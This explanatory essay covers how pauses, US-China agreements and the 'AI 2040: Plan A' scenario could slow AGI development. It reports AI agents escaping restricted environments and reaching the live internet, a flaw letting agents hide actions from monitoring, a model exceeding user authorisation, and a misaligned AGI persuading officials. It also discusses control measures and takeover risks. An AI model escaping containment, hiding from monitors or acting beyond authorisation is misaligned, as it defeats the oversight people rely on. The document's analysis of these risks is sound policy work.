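An AGI can choose the quickest route still open to it, so slowing one route may not lengthen the window by much. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that it could win in eight months with a disease, 14 months by persuading officials or 20 months by hacking. The window is then eight months. Defences that delay the disease route by a year would add only six months to the window, because persuasion would then be the quickest route, at 14 months. Using masks and filters to delay the disease route by another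 year would add nothing.

Persuasion is probably the hardest route to block. It is unclear what would protect an official who gets excellent advice from a misaligned AGI and has no reason to distrust it. Governments could keep AI out of some decisions, but they would also lose its good advice.

### How long one developer can pause

If the leading company stops improving its AI, it delays the most advanced AI in the world only until a competitor catches up. For a pause of length *p* and a lead of *L*,

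Delay = the shorter of *p* and *L*

A company two months ahead can delay the frontier by one month if it pauses for one month. If it pauses for a year, it delays the frontier by only two months, and a company that may be less careful leads for the other ten.

This assumes that competitors keep moving at the same speed. If they get a share *c* of their progress by copying the leader, they slow down when the leader stops, and the longest useful pause becomes

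*L* ÷ (1 − *c*)

If competitors get half of their progress by copying the leader, they will move at half speed while the leader pauses, so a two-month lead allows a four-month pause. But competitors might speed up if the leader's customers and best researchers move to them.

Companies can pause for longer if they pause together, because the limit is then their lead over the nearest developer outside the group. If every American company paused, the limit would be their lead over Chinese companies, which has averaged about seven months. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called for "an extra year or two". Getting that much time would probably require either China's cooperation or a longer American lead, which might be achieved by restricting chip sales, for example.

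A joint pause also requires each company to know that the others have stopped, since each would gain by training in secret while the rest wait. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and finally cooperating worldwide. Anthropic committed to bringing in evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Evaluators could eventually confirm that a company had paused, but neither company promised to pause.

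### The pauses of 2026

AI companies stopped some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into other organisations' computers. Most of the stoppages affected *reinforcement learning*, a kind of training in which a model attempts tasks and its developer rewards success.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release | Two weeks (announced on 18 August) |
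| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Its riskier reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks (announced on 31 August) |
| OpenAI | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, from 20 September |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No new date announced when the news broke |

None of these stopped a company's AI research altogether. OpenAI continued smaller training runs while its largest was on hold in August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Campus Technology's *OpenAI Pumps Brakes on Frontier AI Training After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI used the smaller runs to study how its models behaved and to test its safeguards.

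OpenAI began the September pause after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software, moved between systems and reached the live internet, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI repaired these weaknesses, blocked internet access and resumed training on 1 October.

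The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research had found other vulnerabilities during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the patches.

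OpenAI's two general pauses lasted 25 days in total, less than the seven weeks or so that a leading model typically stays in front. They are therefore consistent with the view that a company can't stop for long without losing its lead. They do show that a company will stop expensive work when it has an obvious security problem. OpenAI said its new security standards caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But it resumed once it had fixed its security, which is much easier than making its models trustworthy. Eleven days would not have been long enough for the full investigations that METR wants after serious incidents.

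Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is a different kind of delay because it slows AI research only if OpenAI also stops using the model internally. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised, according to Reuters' account of a Wall Street Journal report. Keeping it from the public protects customers and denies competitors a model to imitate, but if OpenAI keeps using it, the gap between what the company has and what outsiders know about grows.

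### What the United States and China have agreed

After a summit in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, but they didn't agree on what to call either one. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House set up a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's name for AI of any kind, while China's State Council confirmed an "AI Dialogue".

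Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said before the next summit that the talks were meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and create a direct line for serious incidents (Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). A direct line could help people notice an attack and find out whose AI is responsible sooner, but it would not slow anything down.

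Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Bessent, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that this agreement did not appear in any written statement. Both governments promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. The United States had tightened its restrictions on chip sales only days earlier.

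A slowdown seems especially distant on the American side. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump rejected "any form of globalist regulation" that might stifle AI. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, but this is not the government's position. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in December (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

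### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a year-by-year story about how the two countries could slow down together. The group calls it a recommendation, not a prediction. In the story, the American government makes good decisions throughout, while other governments behave as they plausibly would.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) is a summary of the scenario by a blogger who wrote parts of it. In the scenario, alarming incidents in the late 2020s convince the American government that AI is getting out of control. The government believes it can't slow down alone, so it offers China a joint system of regulation. China accepts, partly because it has the same worries and partly because it is losing the race and would prefer a tie. Without the deal, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

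Under the deal, existing companies continue to train and sell AI, but only up to a limit on capabilities that both countries raise at the same time. Around 2035, when AI matches the best human experts at almost everything, the countries stop raising the limit. AI systems stay near that level until about 2040.

Roughly the first half of this ten-year delay postpones AGI. Only the second half lengthens the window, by keeping AGI from becoming superintelligence. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the scenario, told Axios that he wanted development to take perhaps a decade instead of one year.

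The extra years are mainly for alignment research by AI systems that people don't yet trust. These systems work in guarded data centres whose outside connections are so slow that smuggling out a model's file would take decades. Other AI systems, from different companies and countries, watch everything the untrusted systems do and report anything suspicious to humans. Researchers also build deliberately misaligned systems to see what they try. These measures would not contain a superintelligence, so the limit stays where it is. Once people have checked that the AI systems aren't faking their research, billions of them can study alignment.

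In the scenario, AI lie detectors are reliable by 2037 and alignment is an established science by 2038. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a sympathetic review, estimates about a 70% chance that lie detection will be reliable in time. It also raises the concern that an AI might sincerely but wrongly believe it is aligned, and so pass the test.

Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons for not taking fifty years. Treaties break down. The United States left its nuclear deal with Iran after about three years, and its main treaty with Russia on long-range nuclear weapons expired in 2026. Hidden projects catch up, and better chips and algorithms eventually let small groups build dangerous AI on equipment nobody can track. Meanwhile, the world still has to survive nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and other dangers that an aligned AI might have prevented.

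### Checking that nobody cheats

The deal relies on tracking chips rather than on trust. Only a few companies can design the chips, and only a few factories can make them. Both governments would license every customer for new chips and send inspectors to the factories. They would trace existing chips through sales records and the heavy electricity use of large data centres, then move nearly all of these chips to approved sites where the other side's auditors can install monitoring equipment.

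According to Astral Codex Ten, this equipment would take one to two years to develop. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), an Oxford report, is a little more cautious, concluding that countries could verify rules for AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One method would use special-purpose devices in each data centre and a jointly checked facility that can run tests without revealing either side's secrets.

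The AI Futures Project expects inspectors to find 98.5% of existing chips. It calculates that if a government hid the other 1.5% and used them to build the most dangerous military AI it could, it would need more than ten years to produce an intelligence explosion.

That figure is roughly what one would expect from the project's own rule of thumb, that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If *G* is the amount of computing power relative to some starting point, then

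Speed-up = 5^(log₁₀ *G*)

With 1.5% of the chips, *G* is 0.015, and an explosion that would take one year with all the chips takes about 19 years. The weak point is the algorithms, because the explosion would take less than four years if the hidden project found or stole algorithms that do ten times as much with each chip.

Plan A makes such improvements easier to get by requiring companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project wants this so that outsiders can check the companies' safety claims and no company gains by racing to develop secret algorithms. The review supports the goal but raises concerns about whether governments can suppress hidden projects, since the argument depends on uncertain guesses about how many chips such a project would need.

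Another objection comes from a commenter on *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, who doubts that the world could have millions of AI systems as good as the best human experts for years without one of them producing superintelligence. Someone replied by asking who would produce it, since every legal project is open to inspection. This is a good answer as long as the inspections work, which requires the AI systems doing the inspecting to resist any attempt by the others to deceive or recruit them.

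### If the deal breaks down

Plan A slows software much more than hardware. It argues that AI is easier to align if it becomes more capable through larger models that reason in readable language rather than through cleverer designs whose reasoning people can't follow. The world therefore keeps building chips, all of which would still exist if the deal failed.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this to stopping a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with wood. He applies the project's rule of thumb to its own forecasts of chip production.

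| Deal fails in | Computing power relative to 2030 | Time for an explosion that would have taken a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 1 | 1 year |
| 2033 | about 100 | about 2 weeks |
| 2040 | about 10,000 | less than a day |

Banned algorithms also accumulate. Everyone can read about them, so a country that abandons the deal can use all of them at once. More countries and companies have enough chips to start an intelligence explosion, and each might go first for fear that another will.

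Plan A proposes *mutually assured compute destruction*, modelled on nuclear deterrence. The United States would put nearly all of its data centres in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would put its own in Canada. Each country's chips would also stop working unless they regularly received an encrypted message from the other country. If one side cheated, the other would destroy the cheater's data centres and stop sending the messages.

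Davidson doubts that this would work. If the intelligence explosion takes two weeks, inspectors who need several days to be sure of a violation may be too late. The cheater could copy its best model elsewhere before its data centres are bombed, and it would have had time to plan how to defend them.

He worries even more that a government would not go through with it. Suppose the United States cheats. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own in return, along with much of its economy. It would also have to destroy robots and chip factories to stop the United States from rebuilding quickly. The exchange would leave China further behind. In the scenario, China has a little over half as much computing power as the United States by 2040, but if both lost their data centres and had only the chips they keep in storage, it would have a tenth as much. China would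 therefore strike only if it was firmly convinced that the explosion might end in a takeover.

Deterrence could also fail by leading to an unwarranted attack. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, points out that a panel of experts would probably disagree about whether a dangerous intelligence explosion had begun, whereas radar can detect a missile launch. A government might destroy its rival's data centres by mistake, or on purpose because its own economy depended less on data centres.

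Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems carry out the destruction automatically. That would remove the hesitation, but it would also give those systems the power to destroy most of the world's industry while alignment was still not fully solved.

The review gives a better reply to the hardware objection, which is that researchers learn more about alignment while chips accumulate, and an explosion doesn't have to run at top speed. If alignment takes five years and the deal breaks down after three, two years of work remain, compared with four if there had been no deal and the window had lasted one year.

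But people could correct some mistakes during a year-long intelligence explosion, and hardly any during a two-week one. It took people nine days just to work out who had attacked Hugging Face. So a deal that collapses halfway is worth having only if the early research matters more than the chance to react later.

Davidson's view depends on how high the risk would be without the deal. If an intelligence explosion is 99% likely to kill everyone anyway, a faster one hardly matters. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented an explosion, and the risk would have been only 10%, Plan A might create the danger it is supposed to prevent.

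He leans towards limiting chips first and allowing software to improve slowly. This leaves fewer chips available to speed up AI development if the deal fails. Governments could also allow more chips later if they had to, whereas nobody will want to demolish thousands of data centres. The drawbacks are that AI may become harder to understand sooner and that hidden projects can steal software more easily than hardware. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement favours a similar plan and thinks that tight limits on chips alone could gain 15 to 30 years.

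### Would governments agree to it?

Plan A doesn't expect the current American government to adopt its recommendations. Kokotajlo told Axios that it is "still good to recommend what would actually be good" even if the audience probably won't listen. The argument is that governments look for a plan once a crisis has begun and will choose from those that already exist.

According to the critique, China is unlikely to feel that it needs the deal. The United States leads in AI by about eight months, by its estimate, but China leads in batteries, electricity generation, industrial robots and much else, and its leaders may not believe that they are about to lose. The AI Futures Project replied that whichever country is behind will want a deal more, so if China catches up, the United States should become keener. But both countries have to agree, so the best time for a deal may be when neither knows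 who would win, and that period could be short.

The critique also objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disagreements. In the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it but Chinese regulators don't, so the two presidents argue, bargain and threaten each other until China gives in. Without a better way to settle disputes, governments may hesitate to put their economies within reach of a rival's bombs. The AI Futures Project answered that its loose arrangement would still improve on the present, and invited critics to propose a better one.

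The closest precedent is not encouraging. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put atomic energy under international control, and the Soviet Union refused. According to the review, the plan was not hopelessly far from succeeding, and the two countries involved today are further from a cold war than the United States and the Soviet Union were then. But the United States and the Soviet Union did not agree on even a partial ban on nuclear tests until 1963.

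### Stopping altogether

Some critics think Plan A is too permissive. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues there propose an agreement, led by the United States and China, to halt dangerous AI development. It would limit the size of training runs and restrict dangerous research, but people could keep using today's safe applications. Development would resume only once it no longer carried catastrophic risks.

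A commenter on the announcement of Plan A goes further and wants to make it a crime to spread new knowledge about AI. The commenter argues that controlling data centres isn't enough, because somebody may publish an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. The commenter puts the chance of extinction or a permanent loss of control at 98% if the big companies continue roughly as they have.

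In reply, another commenter asked what would happen if inspectors from both governments learned of such an algorithm and kept it secret. Each government could then run it without the other knowing. Kokotajlo argued that restricting what researchers may say would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

Plan A describes a near-total halt as an alternative, called Plan S, and Kokotajlo concedes that it might even be better than Plan A. According to the review, Plan S would be harder to sustain. Hidden projects would be more dangerous, since there would be no trusted AI to counter them, and voters would get none of the wealth that makes Plan A attractive. Slowing research tenfold might also require intrusive surveillance of researchers, because the line between legitimate computer science and forbidden AI research isn't clear.

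One commenter would use the extra time to make people more intelligent, so that they can better solve alignment. Kokotajlo thinks this is almost impossible for most of the world's population in less than 30 years, and unlikely even in 60. On that estimate, a halt would have to last far longer than most treaties have.

### What the delay costs

Delaying an AGI that could cure diseases means that people die whom it would have saved. About 60 million people die each year, or roughly 0.75% of everyone alive. Suppose an aligned AGI would immediately prevent all of those deaths, and a misaligned one would kill everybody. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would then save more lives in expectation than it loses if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than 0.75 percentage points. A ten-year delay would have to lower the risk by about 7.5 points.

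Greenblatt estimates the risk at 7% with a ten-year slowdown and 75% with almost no effort to reduce it, a difference that would easily justify a ten-year delay. Someone who puts the initial risk at only 2% should reject a delay anywhere near that long, at least on these assumptions. But the assumptions overstate how many deaths a delay would allow, since no AGI could prevent every death immediately.

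Plan A would deliver most of the benefits before 2040. Its AI systems are as good as the best human scientists by the middle of the decade, and Astral Codex Ten suggests they might cure cancer by 2035. Under the plan, the American economy grows by a little over 80% a year. The review considers this too high, but its own guess is still 30% to 60%. A government that stopped AI at today's level would give up much more of these benefits.

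The other large drawback of a slowdown is the power it gives to whoever enforces it. To check what the chips are doing, governments would get physical access to unencrypted AI traffic. If businesses, politicians and ordinary people do most of their work with AI, this would give governments access to nearly everything. According to the critique, Plan A allows AI services that keep no records, but only on 100,000 chips' worth of computing power out of about 100 billion, or one part in a million.

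The AI Futures Project replied that surveillance would be even worse if a few companies or one government won the race in secret. It added that Plan A would still work if a much larger share of services were private. But the two governments could agree to drop the privacy rules and keep everything else, and the public would have little power to stop them.

Plan A would spread frontier AI across many countries and companies so that none of them becomes dominant. Davidson fears that this could have the opposite effect if the deal failed. China would have caught up in algorithms and nearly caught up in chips, and its industrial strength might then let it win. He considers a single global dictator one of the worst possible outcomes, but he thinks Plan A reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases the risk of such a dictatorship.

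The plan also ends with humans deliberately giving up some of their power. In about 2040, once experts are confident that the AI systems are aligned, governments give the systems the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Politicians still make everyday policy, but they can no longer start a war or stage a coup that the AI systems reject. This is meant to permanently remove the danger of broken treaties and secret projects.

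Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in November 2026 that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI, according to VOA. He finds it hard to imagine humans keeping control alongside something a thousand times smarter. If the experts in Plan A are wrong about alignment, humans will not be able to take back control after the handover.
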